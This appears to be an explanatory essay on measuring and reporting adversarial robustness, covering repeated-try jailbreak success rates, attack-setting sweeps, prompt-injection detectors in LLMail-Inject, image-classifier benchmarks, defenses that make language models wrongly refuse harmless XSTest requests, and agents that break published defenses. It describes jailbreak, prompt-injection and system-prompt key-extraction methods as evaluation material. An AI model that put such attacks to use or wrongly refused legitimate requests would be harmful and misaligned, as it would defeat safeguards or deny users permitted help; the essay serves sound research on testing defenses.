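Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends it again. The success rate for a single try is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attacker who can try many times will succeed.

A test with one try per harmful request would give a 1% attack success rate for both of the following models, but their rates differ when the attacker gets more tries. The first model has a 1% chance of complying on each try, for every request, and the tries are independent. After 100 tries per request, the attacker has succeeded on about 63% of the requests, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The second model always complies with 1% of the requests and never with the others, so the attacker's success rate is still 1% after 100 tries, or after a million.

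Real models fall between these extremes. If θᵢ is the chance of success per try on request i, and the tries are independent, the share of requests on which at least one of N tries succeeds is

success-at-N = 1 − average of (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ

For a given average chance of success per try, the share of requests that succeed at least once over repeated tries is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. Luo and Han's results for harmful requests sent without any attack show how much models differ.

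| Tries per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 11% | 9% |

Vicuna, an early open model, complies with nearly every request if the attacker tries often enough. GPT-4o is much closer to the model that complies with only a fixed set of requests. Its attack success rate rose from 7% after five tries to 11% after 80, whereas it would have reached about 69% if all requests had been equally vulnerable.

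Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict success after many tries from a smaller test. They assume that the chances θᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, this gives

success-at-N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests that still hold out shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so success grows faster when α is larger. One passage in their paper describes this the other way round, but the formula is clear.

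A test of the method used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two automatic judges, with 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates. Predictions of success-at-1,000 from 100 tries per request were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats the success rate observed for each request as its true chance of success, was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries can never succeed.

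The number of tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous, so testing only single tries can mislead a developer. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly scrambles letters and capitalization did worse on a single try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks. By 15 tries the scrambling attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

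Inverting the same formula gives Budget@τ, the number of tries an attacker needs to succeed on a share τ of the requests. For the scrambling attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues predicted from 200 tries that an attacker would need 466 to succeed on 95% of requests, and the actual number was 484. Two other predictions were 382 (actual 320) and 197 (actual 223). Budget@τ is easy to understand, and a service can compare it with its query limit.

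Budget@90% also depends heavily on the judge. After 1,000 tries of the scrambling attack on Llama-3.1-8B, one judge counted 98% of the requests as broken and the other 88%, so Budget@90% is below 1,000 by the first judge and above 1,000 by the second. A judge's false alarms also accumulate as the number of tries grows, so anyone who reports success after 1,000 tries should check a sample of the successes by hand.

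The beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations that Feng and colleagues tested. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a combined attack that it didn't fit, because some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others only rarely. The basic formula also doesn't allow for requests that never succeed. If a model always refuses 10% of the requests, success levels off at 90%, whatever the budget. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this case, but a short test can't easily distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Authors should therefore mark which points on a curve they measured and which they predicted.

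They should also say what counts as a try. The formulas above assume independent tries, but many attackers learn from each refusal. *Fair ASR* (2026) lets the attack use earlier responses to write the next prompt, and counts every response from the target model as one call, including responses requested in a batch. It then reports success at every budget up to a maximum, along with the average number of calls used. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead combines success and effort in one score by giving less credit to a success that took more steps. A single score is convenient for ranking attacks, but unlike a curve of success against budget, it can't distinguish an attack that succeeds quickly on a few requests from one that succeeds slowly on many.

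### Many settings, one budget

An attacker whose first method fails can also change that method's settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) object that papers usually report an attack's success at one or a few settings. They ran two attacks on 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, and they varied the rewriting model's instructions and the number of rounds. Bijection learning uses examples to teach the target model a letter code, then sends the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code changed and how many examples the attack used.

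| Attack and target | Settings tested | Mean success | Best single setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last column, which Maple and colleagues call union coverage, is the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting. It is 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share for the best single setting. A developer who read only that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 17% of the requests would miss more than half of those that got through. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended the same kind of count for image classifiers, treating an image as broken if any of the attacks tried on it succeeds.

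Maple and colleagues also propose a variant sensitivity measure,

(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

which is near 0 if all settings work equally well and near 1 if only a few work. It is 0.80 for bijection learning on Mistral-7B. But the result depends on which settings the authors choose to include, since adding useless ones lowers the mean. In this case, the six most successful settings had a mean of about 66%, and for those alone the measure is only 0.19. By the paper's own definition, those six settings left all 26 letters unchanged. The best setting on each of the other two models did too, so the attack worked best when it didn't encode anything.

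The gaps are hard to interpret because using 36 settings also gives the attacker 36 tries. An attacker who ran the best setting 36 times would probably have broken more requests than in one run. Maple and colleagues ran PAIR with a single stream of attempts so that repeated sampling would not affect their results, but they still compared the union of several runs with one run. Union coverage is a useful warning to a defender whether the gain comes from variety or from extra tries. To show that variety itself helps the attacker, Maple and colleagues would have needed to give the single setting as many queries as the union.

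Luo and Han's framework, CASCADE, includes such a rule. They sort attacks into groups of similar methods and give every attack in a group the same number of queries per request, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each. With 36 queries, an attack with four variants could try each of them nine times. A request counts as broken if any of the 36 queries succeeds. The plain request gets the same number of queries as a baseline.

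An attack's success rate can be misleading without the baseline of repeating the plain request. With 80 queries per request, this baseline succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, more often than any of the four attacks that use a language model to write prompts. On GPT-4o, it succeeded only 11% of the time, while the best of the four attacks reached 87%. Without the baseline, that attack's 91% on Vicuna would have looked more impressive than its 87% on GPT-4o.

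The budgets range from 5 to 80 queries across groups, so the rule supports comparisons only within a group. It also leaves out the computation that attackers do on their own machines. This is reasonable for a threat model about a hosted service, because the provider can limit queries but not computation elsewhere.

Maple and colleagues anticipate the objection that testing many settings takes too many resources, and reply that authors need to report only the settings they tested, and that many already run several before choosing one for the headline result. But success rates for each setting aren't enough to calculate union coverage, because they don't show whether different settings broke the same requests. If authors publish the outcome of every attempt on every request, readers can calculate the success rate for any combination of the tested settings and at any smaller budget.

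## Reporting accuracy with and without attack

Even the results of every attack don't show whether the defended model performs its task well. In the extreme case, a CIFAR-10 classifier labels every picture "cat". No attack can change its answer, so the attack success rate is 0% if success means a changed answer. Its robust accuracy is 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures show cats. This is slightly higher than the 9% that PixelDefend kept against the attack by Athalye and colleagues.

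This classifier's clean accuracy is also 10%, while an ordinary undefended network gets about 95%, so reporting clean accuracy makes the problem obvious. Many defenses make a model slightly more like this classifier by reducing its sensitivity to changes in its input, including some changes that matter. The 2019 checklist therefore includes reporting the model's accuracy both with and without attack.

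### When robustness is worth the lost accuracy

Suppose model A classifies 95% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones, while model B manages 85% and 50%. Let p be the share of inputs that attackers have altered. If every mistake costs the same, the two error rates are

errors of A = 0.05(1 − p) + 1.00p

errors of B = 0.15(1 − p) + 0.50p

B makes 10 more mistakes than A per hundred clean images and 50 fewer per hundred attacked ones. If p is the fraction of images that are attacked, A and B make equally many mistakes when 0.10(1 − p) = 0.50p, which gives p = 1/6. B is therefore the better choice only if attackers alter more than about one image in six. On a photo service where they alter one in a thousand, B would make nearly three times as many mistakes as A.

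However, mistakes rarely do equal damage. If a mistake on an attacked input does 100 times as much damage as one on a clean input, B becomes the better choice once attackers alter about one input in 500. Carlini and colleagues write that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very rare and mistakes under attack do little damage. The share p may also depend on the choice of model, because people are more likely to attack a system if their attacks work.

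Authors can't know p or the costs for every user, but if they report both accuracies, users can do this calculation with their own figures.

### Defenses that refuse suspicious inputs

Some defenses use a detector and refuse to classify any input that it flags as an attack. The detector's true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked inputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

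Most detectors give each input a score, and the defender chooses a threshold above which the system refuses the input. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more clean inputs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. A detector that flags inputs at random produces a diagonal line, and a good detector produces a curve far above it.

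The area under a detector's ROC curve is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one. For the LID detector, this area was about 99% in one test in the paper that introduced it, but the detector did little better than random flagging against the high-confidence attack by Athalye and colleagues. An ROC curve therefore describes a detector's performance against one attack, and authors should draw it for the strongest adaptive attack they have.

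Refusals can also make clean accuracy look better than it is. Suppose a system receives 1,000 clean images, refuses 200, classifies 792 correctly and gets 8 wrong. Its accuracy on the images it accepted is 99%, but it classified only 79.2% of all 1,000 correctly. Authors should report all three counts at the threshold they recommend. Carlini and colleagues add that noisy but harmless inputs may need a separate test, because refusing them is acceptable in only some applications.

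The consequences of rejecting an attacked input also depend on the application, so authors should report what happens after a rejection. When an upload filter rejects a doctored picture, the attack has failed, but a self-driving car whose classifier rejects a doctored stop sign must still either stop or keep driving.

### What a 5% false-positive rate means when attacks are rare

In the prompt injection contest LLMail-Inject, Abdelnabi and colleagues set each detector to flag less than 5% of harmless emails. A shared limit makes detectors easier to compare, because none can gain recall by flagging far more harmless emails than the others. The researchers chose the settings using an existing test set and 300 synthetic emails, then checked them on 1,000 real emails from Enron, the American energy company. The real emails were longer and contained many ordinary instructions, such as requests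 to send a report.

| Detector | Harmless Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker, which reads a language model's internal activity (two versions) | 4.0% and 5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5.0% |
| All of them, flagging an email if any one does | 10.0% |

The judge had flagged none of the synthetic emails, so authors should say what kind of clean inputs they used to measure a false-positive rate.

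When attacks are rare, even a 5% false positive rate can make most alarms false. The judge caught 99.4% of the contest's first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. If a company receives a million emails and 100 of them are attacks, a judge with these rates catches about 99 attacks and also flags about 50,000 harmless emails, so only about one flagged email in 500 is an attack. If half the emails were attacks, about 95% of the emails flagged by the same judge would be attacks. The ROC curve doesn't show this difference because its rates don't depend on how common attacks are. Authors who have a particular use in mind should therefore estimate how many false alarms a day their threshold would cause.

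In the same mailbox, using all the detectors together would double the false alarms to about 100,000 and catch at most one more attack. But this comparison uses a fixed collection of attacks, so it understates how much the combination helps against attackers who adapt. In the contest, where teams could adapt, 32% of those that tried the hardest email task with GPT-4o-mini eventually got past the judge alone, and 17% got past all the defenses together. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider a 10% false-positive rate too high for a deployed system without further tuning.

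### Combining attacks image by image

Evaluators who run several attacks have to combine the results for each image. Suppose a model classifies 100 numbered images correctly before any attack. Attack A makes it misclassify images 1 to 40, and attack B makes it misclassify images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy. But an attacker who has both can use whichever works on a given image to cause errors on images 1 to 70, which leaves 30% accuracy.

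To write this as a formula, let s(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The right figure to report is

mean over x of [ min over a of s(a, x) ]

The minimum is inside the mean, so the evaluator first finds the most damaging attack for each image and then averages over the images. Averaging over the images first and then taking the minimum over attacks gives the accuracy under the single best attack, which is 60% here. The correct figure cannot be higher than that. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, together they leave 20% if they break entirely different images and 60% if they break the same ones. Readers can't tell from the two separate averages where in that range the correct figure falls.

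Averaging over attacks is even worse. If the evaluator adds a third attack that never works, the average accuracy in this example rises from 60% to 73%, although the attacker can still use the first two. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) mentions such averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

Carlini and colleagues concede that accuracy under the single most effective attack is often close to the combined figure in practice. They still recommend the combined figure, partly because it prevents uninformative comparisons in which one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y. If both defenses face the same threat model, the stronger one is whichever classifies more images correctly no matter which of the attacks is used.

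Per-image results also help evaluators find faults in their attacks. If A uses the model's gradients and B only queries the model, A should succeed on almost every image that B does. The 30 images that only B broke would then be a strong sign that the defense hides its gradients and that A could be improved.

### Accuracy at every ε

Robust accuracy at one value of ε is a single point on a curve that starts at the clean accuracy, where ε = 0, and falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes. Two models might both have 50% robust accuracy at 8/255, but one could drop to zero by 10/255 while the other still has 40%. The first would be a poor choice for anyone who isn't sure that attackers will stay within 8/255.

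A curve also lets readers compare papers that chose different limits. The papers on the two ICLR 2018 defenses that withstood attack used limits of ε = 0.031 and ε = 0.015. Athalye and colleagues report that the defense tested at 0.031 keeps over 70% accuracy at 0.015. Without a curve, readers could be sure only that it keeps at least 47%, its accuracy at 0.031.

A model's true accuracy under attack can't rise as ε grows, so a rising curve means the attack is at fault. If the curve levels off above zero, either the attack is failing or the model's output doesn't depend on its input, as with the classifier that always outputs "cat". For this reason, Carlini and colleagues want the curve to continue until the attack always succeeds.

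Drawing the curve doesn't have to take much extra work. Some attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, so the evaluator only has to sort the images by the size of that change. For attacks that need a fixed ε, the evaluator can use a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the model fails on each image.

### Attack settings and broken rivals

Authors must list their attack settings, not just name the attack, because the settings can change the measured accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested a defense by Xiao and colleagues that had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the ready-made set of four attacks mentioned earlier, reduced it to 18.50%. One of the four, Square Attack, uses only queries to the model and normally starts from one random point. When Croce and colleagues ran it from 30 random points, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

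Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report every attack setting and how they chose it. Readers can then judge how hard the authors tried to break their own defense. Default settings were tuned for other models, so authors who tried ten starting points and several step sizes have at least looked for a stronger attack.

The checklist also calls for authors to quote the lower accuracy figure for a rival defense that has since been broken. The choice of figure can reverse a paper's conclusion. Suppose a new CIFAR-10 defense keeps 55% accuracy at ε = 0.031 under strong adaptive attacks. That is far below the 79.16% that Buckman and colleagues reported for thermometer encoding, but well above the 30% that Athalye and colleagues later measured for it. If papers keep quoting the old figure, researchers who attack their own defenses properly will seem to have weaker defenses than those who don't.

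To follow this rule, authors have to know which defenses have been broken. Carlini and colleagues recommended RobustML, a website that collects robustness claims and later attacks on them. But Croce and colleagues note that the site relied entirely on evaluations from volunteers, who didn't submit them often enough to keep it up to date.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to track real progress in a field where it is often unclear which of several thousand papers describe defenses that work. Each table has a fixed dataset and threat model. In the ℓ∞ tables, the attacker knows the whole model and may change a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 image by up to 8/255, or an ImageNet image by up to 4/255. Another CIFAR-10 table uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and others test ordinary image corruptions with no attacker.

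For each model, the leaderboard lists clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, the architecture and any extra training data. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The organizers run the tests themselves instead of relying on the authors' figures. If another attack does better than AutoAttack, they list the lower accuracy in a separate column for the best known result. They also flag an entry as possibly unreliable if Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level reached by the gradient attacks.

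To enter, a defense needs a public paper, and its authors must share the trained model with the organizers, though not necessarily with everyone. The organizers may list a model they haven't received, but only temporarily and marked as unverified. The classifier must also meet three technical conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It gives the same answer every time it receives the same input.
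- It doesn't run an optimization procedure while classifying.

These conditions would exclude thermometer encoding, the random resizing defense and Defense-GAN, which between them violate all three. Croce and colleagues explain that such defenses often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust, and that each needs its own attack. They preferred reliable numbers to an open competition, and admit that this may bias the leaderboard. It might therefore be missing an unusual defense that works.

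In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 entry for the ℓ∞ limit had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding one more attack lowered the accuracy under attack to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy as of July 2026.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
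| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method by Sajjad Amini and colleagues that modifies a model after training. They date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. These are AutoAttack results, so the best known accuracy for any of them may be lower.

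Bunzel's main complaint is that robustness papers rarely report how accurate the model would have been without the defense. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a model with 84% clean accuracy lost two points or ten. He compared all 186 robust models on the four lists with undefended ones. Where he had a published accuracy for the same architecture, the robust CIFAR-10 models had lower clean accuracy, by an average of 7.9 points for those defended under the ℓ∞ limit and 4.0 points for those under the ℓ2 limit. The average loss was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

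He had an exact match for fewer than half the models. For nearly all the others he used a similar architecture, which makes those comparisons less reliable. For the leading CIFAR-100 model, he reports a loss of 20.21 points from a baseline of 95.34%, but he uses the same baseline for that substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. The baseline is almost certainly too high for CIFAR-100, where another network of the same family reaches 80.75%.

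The choice of baseline affects whether a defense seems worth using. Suppose again that all mistakes are equally bad, and that the alternative to the leading CIFAR-10 model for the ℓ∞ limit is an undefended model with 0% robust accuracy. If the undefended model has 95.34% clean accuracy, the robust model makes fewer mistakes once attackers alter about 2% of inputs. If the undefended model has 99.5% clean accuracy, the best result Bunzel found, the threshold is about 7%. Authors can remove this uncertainty by also reporting the accuracy of the same network trained on the same data without the defense.

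### Usefulness and wrongful refusals in language models

A language model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, but it is as useless as the classifier that always answers "cat". A less obvious case occurred in LLMail-Inject. One defense, spotlighting, marked untrusted emails by wrapping them in delimiters and replacing their spaces with a random string. When the small model Phi-3 had many emails to read, almost no attack on it succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't process the complicated formatting. They consider the results for GPT-4o-mini more realistic, because that model remained useful with the defense in place.

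Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, warn that a defense which always produces safe but uninformative answers can get a high score. They compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. Half of them covered how well defenses stop attacks, but only five covered whether the defended model stays useful. Their own framework has three measures for a defense. The first is the defense success rate,

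ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate without the defense and α_d is the rate with it. The second is the change in usefulness,

ΔU = U_defended − U_undefended

where U is the score on ordinary tasks, such as the share of mathematics problems the model solves. The third is overhead, the extra text, time and memory that the defense needs.

The defense success rate is relative to α, so it can mislead when α is not reported. On Llama-3-8B, SelfReminder scored 100% against an attack that had worked only 11% of the time. CircuitBreaker scored 89.69%, but it reduced an attack's success rate far more, from 97% to 10%. Authors should therefore report both α and α_d.

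Xu and colleagues measured usefulness on logic, mathematics and question-answering tasks. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, and two defenses that filter out harmful requests caused little or no loss. CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model, caused a small loss. Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, made some correct ones wrong and added about 30 seconds of delay.

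However, these tasks are a weak test of wrongful refusal, because few people would mistake a calculus problem for a dangerous request. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) also uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests written to resemble unsafe ones. The undefended model refused 12.22% of them, compared with 20.56% with Self-Reminder and 28.33% with another defense, RPO. With either defense, the model refused less than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. The experiment used a different type of language model from the one Xu and colleagues tested, but it suggests that a defense can appear harmless on standard tasks and still make a model refuse more legitimate questions.

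How much a higher refusal rate on XSTest would affect a service depends on the share of its requests that resemble those in XSTest. If that share is 1%, the rise of about 16 percentage points under RPO would affect roughly one request in 600. The effect could be much larger for a medical or security service, where many legitimate questions sound alarming. Authors should therefore report the two kinds of refusal separately instead of averaging them, so that developers can weight them to suit their service.

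They also need to define a refusal. *DoubtProbe* (2026) tells a language model judge to count an answer as a refusal only if it withholds the requested help and contains nothing materially useful. A cautious or partial answer counts as an answer. This definition is sensible, but a defense that makes every answer shorter and vaguer would still have a refusal rate near zero, so detecting the damage requires a measure of usefulness such as ΔU.

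*TERM* (2026) plots each defense's success rate against its rate of wrongful refusals and includes the undefended model on the same chart. A defense that refuses everything would appear at the top right, with perfect protection and the worst possible rate of wrongful refusals. For a defense with an adjustable threshold, authors could plot a curve instead of a point, as they would for a detector of doctored images.

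## Releasing code and trained models

Readers can tell from a paper whether it reports clean accuracy and attack settings, but they need the released code to check that the program that produced the results did what the paper describes.

### Why a paper is not enough

Conferences often limit papers to about eight pages, which may be too few to describe a defense completely. A paper might mention that the defense rounds pixel values but not to how many decimal places. The code has to specify every such detail to run, so Carlini and colleagues treat it as the definitive reference for a defense. They also expect mistakes, since even a careful evaluation can have a subtle but fundamental flaw. Outsiders are much more likely to find such a flaw if they can run the code themselves.

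Athalye and colleagues add that nobody can test a claim unless its authors specify the defense completely, with all its settings. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses they studied had complete source code available at the time. Re-implementing the defenses took them five times as long as evaluating their security, and they released their versions so that later critics wouldn't have to repeat the work.

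An attack on a re-implementation is also less conclusive. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend using a newer version of its picture-scoring model, because trained weights were available for that version. The substitution probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy from 46% to 9%, but the defenders could have replied that nobody had attacked their actual model.

Releasing code is not evidence that a defense works. Three of the four defenses with complete code failed completely, and one of the two defenses that held up did not have complete code.

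### What authors should release

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the same trained model that produced their reported results, as far as the software allows. Training usually starts from random weights, so a critic who trains a copy gets a different model. Suppose a paper reports 50% robust accuracy and a critic's attack reduces a copy's accuracy to 42%. The attack may be stronger than the paper's, or the copy may be less robust than the original model. If the critic uses the original weights, only the attack can explain the difference. Releasing the weights also lets people who can't afford to train the model examine it.

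The code needs an installation guide that lists its dependencies, the other software it relies on. Research code can stop working within a few years as that software changes. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tried to run 211 defenses with public code and succeeded with only 46. Most still didn't work after a few hours of effort, mainly because of outdated libraries or missing instructions for installing the software or training the model. The team stressed that this doesn't make the papers wrong. However, few people will check a defense that experts can't run in an afternoon.

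The guideline also calls for a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a single input. Developers usually write their code to test thousands of images quickly, and may spread the defense over several programs. A critic who overlooks one of them will attack an incomplete defense. Critics can use the script to check that their own version gives the same outputs as the original.

Authors who devise a new attack should release its code as well. An error in the attack can make a defense look robust even if the defense's code is correct.

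### SABRE, a defense with a bug in its evaluation

SABRE, a defense designed by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters and reconstructs each image before classifying it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted it for its 2024 meeting. Carlini (2024) showed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that Diallo and Patras's evaluation was wrong.

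The published results were already suspicious, as Carlini explained in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. Diallo and Patras reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, which is impossible because an attacker with that limit can turn every picture solid gray. They also reported 94% accuracy under attack in a test where the defense was only 83% accurate without one. They replied that the defense removes noise from the images, which makes it more accurate. Carlini pointed out that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than the one they had used.

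These figures showed that the attack was too weak but not why, and Carlini found the reason in the released code. The evaluation code replaced the real gradient of SABRE's image transformation with an approximation. That works against defenses without a usable gradient, such as image quilting, but it was a mistake here because the attack could have used the real gradient. Carlini removed the approximation by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The edit didn't change how SABRE classified any image, so he was still attacking the same defense.

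Diallo and Patras answered that their first code release had been incomplete, and published another. The new code rounds pixel values, a step that the paper hadn't described. The amount of rounding depends on ε. By the formula in the code, the defense keeps one decimal place at ε = 0.031 and none at 0.3, where every value becomes 0 or 1. The rounding step did need an approximate gradient, but the evaluation code didn't use one. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell below baseline levels.

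The designers said they had left the step out of the paper because space was short and it wasn't fundamental to their method. Carlini replied that if the step wasn't essential, his first attack had broken the defense, and if it was, the paper should have described it.

They then told him that the defense needed a further change to work on CIFAR-10. He emailed them six times in six weeks to ask for details and appealed to the conference's program chairs, but got no description or code. He published his attacks on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. Later that month, Diallo and Patras sent him code with far more extensive changes, which the paper didn't describe either. He disabled one line of this code during the attack, and robust accuracy fell to 0% again.

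This account of the correspondence comes from Carlini, but anyone with the code can make the same edits and check the results. Without the code, he could have shown that some of the figures were impossible, but he would have had to build his own version of SABRE to attack it. Diallo and Patras could then have said that he had built it incorrectly.

Reviewers accepted the paper even though its code had been released and they could have spotted the impossible figures without running anything. By the end of May there were three versions of SABRE, and readers had no clear way to tell which, if any, had produced the published results. Authors can avoid this confusion by permanently labeling the version they evaluated. If they change the defense later, the new version needs new figures and, as Athalye and colleagues write, a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change.

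### Old defenses as a test for AI agents

Released code is also used to test AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. The AutoAdvExBench team tested whether agents could do the work Athalye and colleagues had done by hand. The team searched 612,495 papers from the previous ten years and narrowed them to about 10,000 on related topics, then to 1,652 that seemed to propose defenses. They tried to run 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another to be worth attacking separately. Of these, 46 worked, yielding 51 implementations because some papers had more than one.

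Readers can't tell from the 211 how many defense papers come with code, because the team also left out near-duplicates such as minor variants of adversarial training.

An agent in this test receives a defense's code, a limit on the permitted changes and 1,000 images to alter. The team counted a defense as broken if the attack cut its accuracy by more than half. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the 51 real defenses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% (11 defenses). The 13% figure is a little uncertain because the paper gives the number of defenses Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke as six in one place and nine in another.

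The agents did much better on 24 defenses that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin had rewritten as simply as possible for a self-study course in 2020. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of them. The team divided each attack into four steps, and their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest why real code was harder to attack.

| Step | Real defenses on which the agent succeeded, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Turn the code into a function from an image to class scores | 31 |
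| Make that function usable for computing gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step gradient attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. An agent's failure is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and treating it as good evidence would benefit authors with messy or outdated code. An agent's success isn't conclusive either, because the team simplified some defenses and may have chosen poor settings for others.

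Giving agents the paper as well as the code didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. This is only weak evidence that code describes a defense better than a paper does, because the agents usually got stuck before the description could have been useful.

By the time Carlini and colleagues published the benchmark at a conference in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 could break 30% of the real defenses, and the best combination of agents could break 37%. Much stronger models have come out since, so agents can probably break considerably more today. In *Claudini* (2026), agents given more than 30 published attacks on language models wrote new ones that outperformed them all.

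Attacking a defense this way cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in the March 2025 tests, depending on the model. At that price, authors who release working code can expect far more scrutiny than in 2018, and they can run such an agent on their own defense before publishing it.

### Closed models and changing versions

Researchers who test a company's closed language model can't release its weights. Often they identify the model only by its product name, which can cover several versions, called snapshots. The company may also update the model to block new attacks without changing the model's name. If an attack from a paper then fails, readers can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the company fixed the weakness.

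*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 gave too little detail to identify the models, and another nine had this problem in part. None of these papers discussed the problem. Many of the 72 use language models as security tools instead of testing their robustness, so the figures aren't specific to robustness papers.

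Evertz and colleagues tested how much the version matters by giving models a secret key and telling them to keep it confidential. They then tried to extract the key in about 1,000 attempts per version, divided among 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the January 2024 snapshot. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. For GPT-4o, the rates ranged from 0.10% to 1.01%, but this tenfold difference is based on only about one success versus ten.

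Open-weight models vary too. People often quantize them, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on quantized models from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.52% | 15.49% | 14.29% | 18.21% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.35% | 58.16% | 63.27% | 19.39% |
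| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.61% | 4.02% | 5.73% | 6.14% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.88% | 29.59% | 6.64% | 11.22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.33% | 16.87% | 10.04% | 21.18% |

They conclude that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable. This is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but the 2-bit version of Llama 2 from Ollama had the lowest rate in the table. It may have been too damaged to follow the attacker's instructions, though the experiment doesn't test this.

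Stating the number of bits isn't enough. Attacks on the 4-bit CodeLlama succeeded 15% of the time on one source's version and 58% on the other's. Even the unquantized Llama 2 gave different results for the two sources, so other settings probably matter too. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask authors who use open models to link to the exact repository and version, and to report the quantization level, prompt format and generation settings. For closed models, they ask for the snapshot's identifier and how and when the authors accessed it.

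The same details matter for a language model that judges whether an attack succeeded. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues used GPT-4 snapshots to detect hateful posts, and one snapshot found 82% of them while another found 41%. A jailbreak study's measured success rate could change just as much if the company replaced the judge's snapshot between two tests.

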